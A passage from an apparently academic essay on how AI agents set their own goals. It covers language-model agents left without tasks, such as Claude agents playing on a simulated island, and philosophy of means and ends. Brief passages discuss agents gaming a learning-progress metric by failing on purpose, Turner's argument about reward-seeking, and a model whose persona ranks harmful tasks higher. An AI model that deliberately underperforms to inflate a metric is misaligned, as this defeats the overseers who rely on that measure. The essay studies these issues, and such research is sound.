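Faldor and colleagues think their method could generate new environments endlessly. The language model's judgment of what is interesting may be learned from people, but the model is also given a growing archive of the agent's discoveries, which they suggest could lead it well beyond the human data. Their longest run produced 200 tasks from three starting descriptions. None of the three had moving objects, but many of the new tasks had moving platforms, levers or buttons. The researchers searched online for the same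 environments and did not find them.

They admit that they cannot rule out that the system is producing environments similar to those in its training data, but argue that this would still be useful. The evidence that it does more than this is modest. Moving platforms and levers are standard parts of video games, so the tasks look like new combinations of familiar elements. A run of 200 tasks is also far too short to show that the system would keep producing new ones, especially since the robot did no learning during the run.

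*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* raises a more general objection, that current language-model agents explore "stochastically" and not curiously. A language model is a fixed rule that turns a text into probabilities for what comes next. As an agent gains experience, the text changes, and chance determines which of the likely continuations appears, but the rule stays the same. This describes Voyager well, since nothing it finds in Minecraft can change GPT-4's standard for what is interesting. SIMA 2 is a partial exception, because practice changes the agent that acts, but not the Gemini model that sets its tasks.

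This objection is stronger against calling the agents curious than against calling their goals open-ended. A fixed rule for choosing goals can produce an endless series of different goals if each new one depends on what came before. Learning progress is also a fixed rule, and an agent that follows such a rule can still reach goals its designers never thought of.

The claim that these agents merely replay human preferences also assumes that language models choose goals as people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions as a goal and then tried to guess its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. Some recipes contained clues to others. Players earned nothing extra for learning the recipes,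 so they were largely free to choose their goals.

Molinaro and colleagues compared the choices of 175 people with those of five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model played 50 games. People gradually explored and learned to make different potions, and differed a lot from one another. Most models either found one recipe and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as a university student would, helped only a little. The results held when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words, and when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played the on-screen version that people had used.

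This result is good evidence that a language model's own choice of goals is a poor guide to what people would choose. It is weaker evidence against OMNI, which asks the model what humans would find interesting, because a model might answer that question well and still choose differently for itself. The result does suggest that explicit instructions to seek variety, like those in Voyager's prompt, may be responsible for much of what researchers credit to the model's taste.

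The lack of variety in each model's behavior may matter more than how much the model differs from the average person. Different people explored the potion game in different ways, while separate runs of the same model behaved much alike. If many agents get their goals from one model, they may all learn similar things and leave the same possibilities unexplored.

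## What language-model agents do when given no task

Voyager's drive was a sentence in a prompt. Without such a sentence, an agent may sit idle, or it may set itself goals anyway. If it consistently prefers some kinds of goal to others, it may have a drive that nobody wrote down.

It is difficult to test what language-model agents do without a task, because a language model produces nothing until it receives some text, and any text can hint at what to do. Several teams have run such tests with very little text.

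### Thirteen agents on an island

The most detailed experiment is in *Is this machine playing?*, by a team at MIT. The researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, control of a body on a small simulated island. They called the resulting agent Eko. The island has platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko reads a list of every object's position and acts through six commands, including jump, pick up, place and throw. The island has no score and no way to win.

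The team ran thirteen Eko agents on the model Claude Opus 4.7, each alone on its own copy of the island for thirty hours. Every hour, the software wiped the agent's conversation and put the objects back where they had started. Only the agent's files survived, including a diary of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any programs it had written.

Each session began with the single word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, it automatically received the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." A file named SOUL.md described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, so the main experiment included a written drive. The researchers removed this drive in a later test.

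The agents spent their time in very different ways. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. Four built towers of ten or more blocks. One spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and rolled the rock at ten cubes set up as bowling pins. Another never got onto a platform, but drew a new figure on the ground in 25 sessions in a row. Its figures included a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. Some agents also rested, answering the automatic messages with a single full stop.

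Many of these goals apply familiar human activities to unfamiliar objects, so the agents did not invent them from nothing. But no one had suggested bowling, and the agents had to find out for themselves how the rock would behave.

### Scoring play

The researchers describe four signatures of play, which they took from philosophers and from students of animal behaviour.

- The agents made up unnecessary rules. One hopped around a ring of eight cubes and forbade itself to touch the ground.
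- They returned to old activities in new forms. One started with simple throwing and catching and worked up to juggling several objects.
- They used make-believe. One laid out twelve blocks as a clock face and, at 16:00, went to stand at the four as the hour hand.
- They held their goals lightly, changing or dropping them along the way.

In one episode, an agent believed it had juggled two blocks for ten cycles and built a monument to mark it. It then tried fifty cycles, and its program reported success after 2.4 seconds. A single thrown block takes about 2.6 seconds to come down, so the agent realised that it had been grabbing each block again just after letting go. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The agent had set this goal itself and no one else would have checked the result, so this is a good example of an agent correcting its own goal-achievement function.

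To measure play, the team had Claude Opus 5 read the records of three agents at a time, one each from Opus 4.7 and two weaker models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, without knowing which was which. It listed episodes of play and used written examples to rate each from 0 to 100 on the four signatures. For make-believe, carrying things in a cardboard box rates 0, and sitting in the box and rowing it like a boat rates 50. Talk counted only if the agent also did something in the world. Over the first ten hours, the Opus 4.7 agents' total scores were about five times those of the Haiku agents on every signature.

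These totals add up the scores of all the episodes, so an agent that does more gets a higher total. The fourth rating is also narrower than its name. It gives the highest score for changing a goal midway, such as turning a tower into a bridge, which shows flexibility but not that the agent was building for the sake of building.

### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent one hour on a fresh island with an assigned goal, and compared it with thirteen agents whose memory files were blank.

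| Goal | Thirty hours of experience | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 62% built more than two; the best built 16 | 15% built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

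Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to know that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. Almost all the experienced agents had discovered this. When the researchers erased every mention of the trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other three goals did not change.

Six agents also discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher, enough to reach the Spire. The researchers did not know their simulator had this effect, which an AI coding tool had added when it wrote the island's code. With the technique in its notes, one agent needed a minute to get a block up there. After the researchers erased it from the notes, the same agent needed 19 minutes.

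This is strong evidence that the agents learned useful things from goals they set themselves, although the team edited the memories of only three agents. It does not show that agents learn more from free play than from directed practice, because no group spent thirty hours practising assigned tasks.

The notes could also hurt the agents' performance. One agent had recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers erased this note. The agent that drew figures on the ground had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and had advised itself not to waste time trying. It never reached a platform, even when the test required it.

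That false belief may also explain why this agent took up drawing, since it had ruled out most of the alternatives. Separate runs of one model behaved similarly in the potion game of Molinaro and colleagues but diverged on the island, probably because each agent there kept reading and adding to its own notes, so that early accidents shaped its later goals.

### Removing the written drive

The researchers then ran five more agents on Opus 4.7 without SOUL.md and with the other instructions cut to little more than where to find the agent's files and the island's controls. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. These agents still built, climbed and experimented without being told to be curious.

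Five agents are too few to rule out a large effect. If only one of the five had reached the Spire, compared with eight of the original thirteen, a drop at least that large would still happen by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers also counted activities from a fixed list, so they could have missed changes in how long or how persistently the agents pursued each one.

This test did not remove every hint either. The agents still had the template for the knowledge file, with instructions to record techniques and to mark each unproven idea as a hypothesis, noting what would confirm or refute it. Reading these instructions every hour gives an agent some encouragement to run experiments.

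The automatic message also stayed. It may explain why the agents kept choosing goals, but it cannot explain which ones they chose, because it doesn't favour climbing over drawing. In the team's earlier trials without the hourly restart, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so their activity depended partly on regular restarts. AI Digest reports that the agents in its AI Village project received a similar message during a week when they could pick their own goals. It urged them to work on whatever they liked, but "not to sleep, wait, or monitor".

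Changing the model had a much more visible effect than removing the file. The team ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, all with SOUL.md and the full instructions. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files.

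However, each model ran inside its own company's coding tool, with that tool's standard instructions, so the tools could explain part of the difference. Comparing only Claude models avoids most of this problem, and the choice of model still made a difference. But Opus is more capable than Haiku and was trained differently, so that comparison cannot separate a stronger inclination to play from a greater ability to do so.

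### A small model told to invent tasks

Explicitly telling an agent to set goals is not enough to produce interesting ones. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B the ability to read, write and list files, and told it to propose its own task whenever the user did not supply one. They also used the prompt to encourage the agent to explore and understand its surroundings, which they call "programmed curiosity".

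Left to itself over many runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs to detect perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in the data used to train language models. The agent solved them well but was poor at choosing what to work on. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often read the same ones repeatedly.

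Some of the repetition came from poor record-keeping. The agent sometimes did not record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result but not the task, and then set itself the same task again. Its tasks became more varied when the researchers had it record the task, the action and the outcome together. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent complied on the next run, but it did not save the request and soon returned to the kinds of tasks it had set before.

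The study is qualitative and used a small model, so it provides little evidence about what larger models would do. Still, this agent had an explicit instruction to be curious and did much less than the Opus agents, which had no such instruction. The surroundings may also matter, since an island with a rock and a ring offers more to do than a folder of program files.

### Eighteen runs with little to do but think

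In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested six models from four companies, running each three times. Szeider told each agent in the prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who answered only when asked. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's final text in one cycle became its starting point in the next.

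Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. Some agents invented a project and carried it out. Others ran experiments on their own thinking, and the rest philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

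One o3 agent recalled what it knew about ant colonies, then designed an algorithm that added a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It wrote a program to test the algorithm and, since it could not run the code, found four bugs by tracing through it. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its notes instead, and treated the failed prediction as a discovery about itself. An Opus agent started from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same one after all its planks are replaced, and then asked what its own identity consisted of.

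The differences between models are suggestive, but each model was run only three times. Szeider set the models' randomness low, which makes repeated runs of the same model more alike. The prompt also gave an obvious subject to models with nothing else to work on, because it described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and explained that it existed in cycles.

Later work suggests that the lack of tools encouraged the philosophizing. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models "free time". When the models could only write, they produced similar essays, 84% of which a language model labelled "contemplative". Their activities varied more when they could run programs and search the web. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures and simulations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models often got confused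 by the tools and quit early. More capable models took more actions and covered more topics, although sessions were limited to ten turns.

### An explicit drive or a trained disposition

An explicit drive is a written criterion, such as a formula for learning progress or the words "novel and interesting" in a prompt. A designer can read, edit or delete it. A trained disposition is a stable tendency, which training leaves in a model's weights, to choose some kinds of goal over others. It can act as a drive because the weights stay fixed while the agent's goals change. But it isn't written in any code or text, and the developer may never have intended it.

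The results suggest that what a model does without a task comes from a trained disposition that prompts can strengthen or suppress. Opus agents set varied goals with or without the curious persona, while other models with the same persona did much less. In Szeider's experiment and in the free-time sessions, models with the same instructions chose different activities. Similarly, Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that debates between copies of one model settled into a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic.

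Deleting SOUL.md would probably not remove such a disposition, because whatever character Claude's training produces remains after the file is deleted. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and states that it plays a crucial role in that training.

The developer may not have intended this disposition. Wang and colleagues had models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models avoided long versions of tedious tasks more than long versions of creative ones. The researchers argue that ordinary training objectives do not explain this, since users often want help with tedious work. But they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they could not tell where the preference came from.

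Prompts can still make a large difference. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks without assigned tasks. The underlying software's standard prompt described the agent as a personal assistant and included the words "You have no independent goals". At first, the agents mostly reacted to messages. After the team removed those instructions and told the agents they were "artificial life, living in the real world", self-started activity rose steeply. One agent later composed over a thousand pieces of music, and another, on the same model, wrote essays and sold a book of them for $5.

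Masumori and colleagues changed several things during the run and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new wording from the agents' own development. The agents also had another kind of drive, because each had a budget and the system treated running out of money as death. The result still fits with the island experiment. If a model is already inclined to explore, leaving out an instruction to be curious may change little, but telling it to have no goals can make it explore less.

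Smaller changes in wording also matter. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found that models strongly avoided a task if its description called the effort futile. The study used older models and offered them ready-made tasks, but the finding is a reason not to treat "whatever you want to do" as a neutral phrase.

It is also unclear how general any one model's disposition is, and a disposition that appears in only one setting would be a poor candidate for a drive. GPT-5 started a project in all three of Szeider's runs, while GPT-5.5 did little on the island. The newer model may have different inclinations, or both may prefer working on documents to moving blocks. One of the GPT-5 agents spent its free cycles building a system for organising its own knowledge, which is somewhat like tidying files on an island.

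Some fairly simple experiments would help explain why agents act without a task. Researchers could run all the models in the same bare tool, in several worlds, to separate the effect of the model from that of the tool and the surroundings. They could also replace the automatic message asking agents to continue with one that makes stopping equally acceptable. If the agents then did nothing, the request to continue must have supplied much of their apparent motivation. The most direct test would compare the same model before and after training on a curious character, to show whether that training had produced the disposition.

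Another approach is to look for the disposition inside the model. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a simple predictor to estimate from the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B how much the model favoured a task. This gave them a direction in the model's activity. When the model chose between two tasks, pushing one up along this direction and the other down could move the chance that it chose the first from about 1% to about 99%. The direction also tracked changes of persona. When the model played an evil persona, the predictor rated harmful tasks above harmless ones, the reverse of its usual ranking.

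Gilg and colleagues studied choices between tasks they supplied, not goals a model made up. But researchers could look for a similar direction in an island agent and test whether weakening it stops the agent from starting new activities. They could try this on Kimi K2.6, whose weights are public, whereas only Anthropic could try it on Opus 4.7.

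## Are self-invented goals only means to the drive?

A robot arm driven by learning progress practises stacking blocks while it is improving, and moves on when it stops improving. This looks like the behaviour of someone who stacks blocks only to improve. If so, all the goals the arm sets itself serve a single purpose, which a designer wrote.

1. The agent adopts a goal only because the goal scores well on the drive.
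2. If an agent adopts a goal only for that reason, it pursues the goal as a means to satisfying the drive.
3. A means is not a final goal, which is a goal pursued for its own sake.

It follows that the agent has just one final goal, the drive, and that its designer chose it.

### Adopting a goal because of the drive

Some agents adopt goals that do not score well on any measure. IMAGINE chooses among its imagined goals with equal probability, so it is as likely to try to grow a lamp as a tree. If a goal scored well simply by being on IMAGINE's list, the agent would satisfy its drive as soon as it drew a goal, before attempting it, so growing the tree could not be a means to satisfying the drive.

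Agents that measure their progress also choose some goals at random. In the example with four goals, 5% of the agent's choices go to a goal it has already mastered. The argument's defenders have a better reply here, because designers include random choices to find out which goals have become learnable. A random choice can therefore be a means to satisfying the drive even if it leads to no progress.

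If an agent's goal selector compares goals by learning progress or difficulty, it is broadly true that the agent adopts them because of the drive. But "because" can refer to a cause or a reason. A thermostat turns on the heating because the room is cold, and a person buys a coat because winter is coming, but only the person acts for a reason. A selector that scores each goal and picks one with probability proportional to its score is more like the thermostat. Whether the agent then pursues the goal as a means to the drive depends on what guides its actions during the attempt.

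### The selector and the policy

In most autotelic robots, one part chooses the goals and another pursues them. Colas and colleagues describe methods for representing and selecting goals as "somewhat orthogonal" to algorithms for learning to achieve them, so a designer can change one and keep the other. The policy learns from success at its current goal and never receives the agent's learning progress. If the arm in CURIOUS starts from the same position and tries to put a cube on the same spot, its policy chooses the same movements whether its learning progress on placing cubes is 0.20 or zero.

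Learning progress counts falls in performance as well as rises, so an agent that had mastered a goal could cheat by failing at it on purpose 100 times and then succeeding 100 times. Its learning progress would be 1, the highest possible score, and it could repeat this forever. An agent that pursued goals as a means to learning progress would have good reason to cheat this way. Training gives the policy no incentive to do so, because each deliberate failure lowers the reward it learns from. The drive affects the policy only by determining which goals it practises.

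The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a policy may not pursue even the reward that trains it directly. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has given it no tendency to press the button itself, because its earlier decisions were about rubbish. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting the reward.

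Turner argues that training favours seeking reward no more than it favours seeking anything else that goes along with reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches its goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking the goal and seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. This is Turner's reply to the objection that training should produce policies that seek reward because it favours policies that get a lot of it.

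An autotelic agent's drive is a measure that never enters its policy's training. If a policy need not pursue the reward it learns from, there is even less reason to expect it to pursue the drive.

In a note added to the essay in 2023, Turner limits the claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without first learning a model of the world. Some other methods keep a table of how valuable each situation is and, under certain conditions, are guaranteed to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, an agent using such a method would eventually travel there to take it. Turner answers that the guarantee does not apply to realistic agents, because it requires trying every action at least once, which would soon kill them. An agent that plans by predicting the reward of each option and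 picking the best also aims at reward in an ordinary sense, but it aims at the reward for its current goal unless the designer has given it the drive's formula to plan with.

Turner also concedes that when an agent trains on a broad range of tasks, each task strengthens only its own skills, while all of them may strengthen a general tendency to seek reward. This applies especially to autotelic agents, since few agents train on a broader range of tasks. But Turner adds that such training favours doing the rewarded activities just as strongly as seeking reward. A goal-conditioned policy is most likely to develop a general tendency to reach whatever goal it currently has as input, which is still not a tendency to seek learning progress.

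Language-model agents separate choosing a goal from pursuing it less clearly. On the island, the same model chose each activity and carried it out, and its files included a description of its curious character. It could therefore consider that curiosity while building a tower, and stop halfway if the tower became dull. In Absolute Zero, one network learns from rewards for both setting and solving problems. In Voyager's prompt, the player's "ultimate goal" is the drive. Turner says starting from a language model changes the situation in ways the essay does not analyse. These agents might well pursue their goals as means to the drive.

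The argument's defenders can also argue that the agent is the whole system, not just the policy. A worker's hands have no information about wages, but the worker still packs boxes for the money. Similarly, the policy cannot detect when progress on a goal ends, but the selector withdraws the goal when it does, so the whole system pursues goals for the sake of progress. That is a fair description of the system over many attempts, but the policy can still aim only at the current goal during each attempt. People, too, sometimes take up a task for a further reason and aim only at the task while doing it.

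### Choosing an end for one reason and pursuing it for another

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt sets out the usual view of means and ends in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992, online 2009): something desirable only for what it leads to has purely instrumental value. The argument about drives relies on this view and also assumes that an agent pursues a goal for the same reason it adopted that goal.

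Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, rejects that assumption. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but does not know which one. She decides to become a surgeon and then pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original wish to settle on a career a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring another end. Choosing surgery satisfies that wish, but her reason for being a surgeon remains. If she had wanted only prestige, she would lose that reason when she stopped caring about prestige. Schmidtz adds that an end can be final and instrumental at once, as when someone runs both for its own sake and to stay healthy. So the third premise is false as stated, and would have to say that a *mere* means is not a final goal.

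However, a drive for learning progress is not much like Kate's wish. Her wish is satisfied when she makes her choice, while learning progress comes only from practice, and the selector switches to another goal when progress stops. An agent with this drive is more like someone who takes up surgery because they enjoy being a beginner.

In *Some Mysteries of Love* (2000), Frankfurt argues that final ends, the things people pursue for their own sake, are themselves useful. Without them, nothing people do has a point and they become dreadfully bored. But an end can meet this need only if they care about it for itself. Frankfurt imagines a man telling a woman that only his love for her makes his life worth living. She would be wrong to conclude that he is using her to give his life meaning, because his love can do that only if he cares about her for her own sake.

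An autotelic agent has a similar structure. Its selector gets useful information about learning progress only if the policy really tries to reach each goal. Otherwise, the success rate would be a poor measure of what the agent can learn.

But Frankfurt's lover would accept no substitute for the person he loves, whereas a learning-progress selector treats two goals with the same progress as interchangeable. The selector is closer to another of Frankfurt's examples, a person who wants to help the sick for their own sakes but does not mind which sick people he helps. Frankfurt counts this concern as disinterested, but not as love. He also thinks people cannot simply choose what they love, while a selector may change an agent's goal every few seconds.

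A fixed starting point also doesn't make every later end a means to it. Schmidtz quotes Frankfurt's view that people can consider what their final ends should be only if their will "is in certain respects already fixed". Someone who cared about nothing would have no basis for choosing. Schmidtz accepts a version of this but compares the starting point to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind. An autotelic agent never leaves its drive behind, which is the more important difference between its case and Kate's.

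### Players who want to win for the sake of the game

Games are a closer parallel, because a player's goals are short-lived too. The philosopher Bernard Suits (1973) identified four elements of a game: a goal, means of achieving it, rules, and a "lusory attitude" (from the Latin for game), which means accepting the rules just to make the activity possible. Hurka's *Games and the Good* quotes Suits's short definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". For example, a marathon runner wants to reach the finish line but won't take a taxi there.

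*Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen, 2019) uses Suits's account to distinguish two kinds of player. Achievement players want to win, for its own sake or for something like prize money. Striving players take on the goal of winning so that they can enjoy the struggle. Nguyen, for example, took up racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment, and tried hard to win during each game. But if a professional offered him free lessons, he could reasonably refuse, because the games would become one-sided. He calls winning a disposable end for striving players because they adopt it for the game and drop it afterwards.

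According to Nguyen, winning has to work as "something very much like a final end" while the game lasts. He describes a ten-year-old boy who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he kept offering his father money to prolong the game. The boy treated winning as a means to the fun of playing, and so gave up chances to win. An agent that fails on purpose to increase its learning progress makes the same kind of mistake. A striving player avoids this mistake by putting the larger purpose out of mind.

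Nguyen describes this as layered agency. The player sets up a temporary agency that cares about winning, while the player's wider interests stay in the background and can end the game if it stops being fun or a fire alarm goes off. An autotelic robot has similar layers, with the policy as the temporary agency and the selector in the background. Unlike the player, who has to put those wider interests out of mind, the policy never had access to the drive. Most such robots also can't stop partway, as the player can, and continue until the attempt succeeds or time runs out.

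Nguyen's account does not fully defeat the argument. A player asked about a move can say that it was meant to win the game, and that they were trying to win in order to have fun. Nguyen accepts that this chain of justification stays intact and that the player only loses sight of part of it. An agent can therefore pursue a goal as if it were a final end, even when the goal's point depends on something else.

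Some philosophers would say that striving players only pretend to want to win. Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, explains that on this view a player really wants to win only if that wish also guides what the player does outside the game. By this standard, a robot's goals would not be genuine either, because the robot does nothing to further a goal between attempts at it.

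Camp rejects the pretence view, but also doubts that players shut out their other concerns as completely as Nguyen suggests. Even skilled players often keep track of their friends' feelings and choose their moves accordingly. The policy in CURIOUS has no access to other concerns, because it receives only the situation and the goal. The island agents are more like Camp's players, because they were only lightly committed to their goals as they played.

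### When a means becomes an end

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that people often keep pursuing something after their original reason for it has gone. He called this functional autonomy, because the new motive grew out of an old one but no longer depends on it. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) gives the example of a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea now that he is a wealthy banker. Similarly, a good craftsman may be unable to do careless work even when careful work loses him money.

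He also cited experiments on animals. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it even when full. In another study, an experimenter put an irritating substance on rats' ears, which made them scratch. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still scratching much more than usual.

A critic asked why, if skills can become motives, people do not walk or get dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that only skills still being learned drive behaviour. A novice driver wants to master driving, but once driving becomes automatic, it serves only other purposes. Interests such as art and science can last a lifetime because nobody ever perfects them.

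This nearly describes an agent driven by learning progress, which drops what it has mastered and keeps practising what it can still improve. But the agent's interest in a skill comes from a formula that scores all its goals, whereas Allport thought each interest had become a motive in its own right and would continue even if the original drive disappeared.

Allport's animal evidence does not always distinguish a motive from a habit. For example, he reports that rats trained on a long path to a goal kept using it for a time after they had learned a shorter one. If they had wanted only to reach the goal, they should have switched. Persistence alone therefore does not show that an agent has a goal. The agent should also find a new way to the same outcome when the old way is blocked or a better one appears.

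### Causal and constitutive means

The word "means" also covers two different relationships. Schmidtz contrasts running two miles to become healthy with running two miles to get some exercise. Running causes better health later, so it is a causal means to health. Running is a form of exercise rather than a cause of it, so it is a constitutive means to exercise.

A self-set goal can be a causal or a constitutive means to competence. Learning to collect 32 pieces of wood is a causal means if it later helps the agent collect 64. It is also a constitutive means, because being able to collect 32 pieces is part of being competent. Florensa and colleagues measured competence as average success over all goals. If an agent has four goals and raises its success rate on one from 0.30 to 0.50, the average immediately rises by 0.05, even if the other three rates stay the same.

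Once an agent has mastered a goal, the goal still counts toward its competence but adds nothing more to its learning progress. An agent driven to seek high average competence therefore has a reason to maintain old skills, while one driven only by learning progress has a reason to stop practicing them.

Constitutive means, which are part of the end they serve, fit the argument less well than causal ones. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a book chapter on the theory of rational choice, grants that some of a person's ends may be part of happiness and so be final ends themselves, but holds that utility theory must still treat them as instrumental. But being part of a further end does not make a goal irreplaceable. Schmidtz points out that someone who runs for exercise could use a stationary bicycle instead, and choose between them by the noise or the strain on the knees. Similarly,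 stacking blocks may be part of the arm's competence, but many other goals may be too.

The drive, in turn, may be a means for the designer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix things people want for their own sake with things they want only because they think these lead to the first kind. A designer may give a household robot a drive for competence only because they think it will make the robot helpful. Even if the argument succeeds and the drive is the robot's only final goal, it may not be something anyone wanted for its own sake.

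### Changing the drive to see whether the goal persists

Kate's case suggests a behavioural test. An agent that pursues a goal merely as a means to the drive should drop the goal when it no longer serves the drive, but if the goal has become final, the agent should keep pursuing it.

1. Let the agent adopt a goal and practise it for some time.
2. Remove the drive's support for the goal. This can mean saturating the drive, so that more practice earns nothing, or replacing it with a different one.
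3. Let the agent choose freely, and compare how often it returns to the goal with how often an agent that never adopted it does so.
4. Block the usual route to the goal, to distinguish a goal from a habit.

The free choice in step 3 is essential. If the experimenter gives the old goal to the policy, the policy will pursue it as well as ever, but this shows only that the agent has kept the skill.

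An agent that chooses its goals by learning progress fails the test because of how it is designed. Once it has mastered a goal, practising that goal yields no more progress, so the agent returns to it only by random choice or because it has begun to forget the skill. Replacing the learning-progress formula would change the agent's choices immediately, however long it had practised.

IMAGINE continues to practise goals it has mastered, but this does not count as a pass. Its selector ignores mastery, so mastering a goal removes none of the goal's original support. The right test is to change the rule IMAGINE uses to select goals. If the new rule excludes a goal, the agent never chooses it again. Goal GAN also returns to goals that have become easy, because its designers wrote a rule that draws a third of its practice goals from a store of old ones. A designer could make any agent pass the test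 by adding a line of code that keeps every goal forever, so a pass means little unless the persistence develops through the agent's own history.

The result is different if the drive changes during an attempt. Suppose an experimenter sets the learning progress for a goal to zero when the arm is halfway to its target. The arm carries on, because the policy's input hasn't changed. The goal therefore passes the test within an attempt but fails it between attempts. Nguyen's players are similar. When a game of charades stops being fun, winning comes to seem pointless to them, but he thinks they had a genuine interest in winning until then. Failing the test between attempts shows that a goal does not last on its own, but not that the agent pursued it only as a means.

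The table gives the results for some of these systems. Those for the first three follow from their designs and not from experiments.

| System | Drive changes during an attempt | Drive changes between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CURIOUS | Goal persists | Goal returns only by random choice or if the new drive favours it |
| IMAGINE | Goal persists | Goal disappears if the new rule excludes it |
| Goal GAN | Goal persists | Similar goals may continue until the generator retrains |
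| Island agents | Not tested | Not tested |

Goal GAN is a partial exception because a neural network generates its new goals. If a designer changed the difficulty limits, the network would at first keep producing the old kind of goals, then gradually change with further training. The same is true of the proposer in Absolute Zero. Turner's argument suggests that such a network may learn to prefer certain kinds of problems rather than the reward itself. If that preference survived a long period of contrary training, it would be the nearest thing in a machine to Allport's functional autonomy.

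Language-model agents are harder to predict. Editing the prompt in SIMA 2 can shift the whole range of tasks, which suggests that its goals follow the drive. The island agents without a written instruction to be curious still explored, but they were new agents that had never had the instruction. Their behavior shows what the model tends to do, but not whether a goal adopted under one drive survives under another. *Is this machine playing?* states that no human intervened during a run, so the team did not change any agent's drive partway through. Masumori and colleagues did change their agents' instructions partway through, and self-started activity rose, but that does not show whether the agents kept their earlier goals.

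The island would be a good place to run the test. Once an agent there had begun a long series of ground drawings, the researchers could replace the file that describes it as curious with one that says it prefers to rest and keep things tidy. They could then compare it with an agent that had the same new file but no memory of drawing.

If only the first agent kept drawing, its goal would have outlasted the written drive, although the model's own inclination to explore would remain. The goal would also have to persist through the agent's notes, its only lasting memory, which the researchers could edit to find out what sustained it. If they removed its plans for future figures but left its drawing techniques, and the agent stopped drawing, the goal had depended on those plans. If it kept drawing, they could also remove its record of past figures to see whether it was continuing the series or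 just using a skill it had.

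## What goal autonomy requires, and which agents have it

Roboticists usually call a machine autonomous if it can do its job without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it finds its way around furniture. *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2007) contrasts this technical sense with the philosophical one, which concerns the capacity to choose one's own goals. Goal autonomy is autonomy in the philosophical sense. An agent has it if its goals are in some way its own, which requires more than choosing the means to other people's ends.

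People disagree about what goal autonomy requires. Some computer scientists ask only whether the goals come from inside the agent. Philosophers have asked whether an agent endorses its own motives, and how it came to have them. Some biologists and cognitive scientists doubt that anything has goals of its own unless it has to keep itself in existence.

### Goals that come from inside the agent

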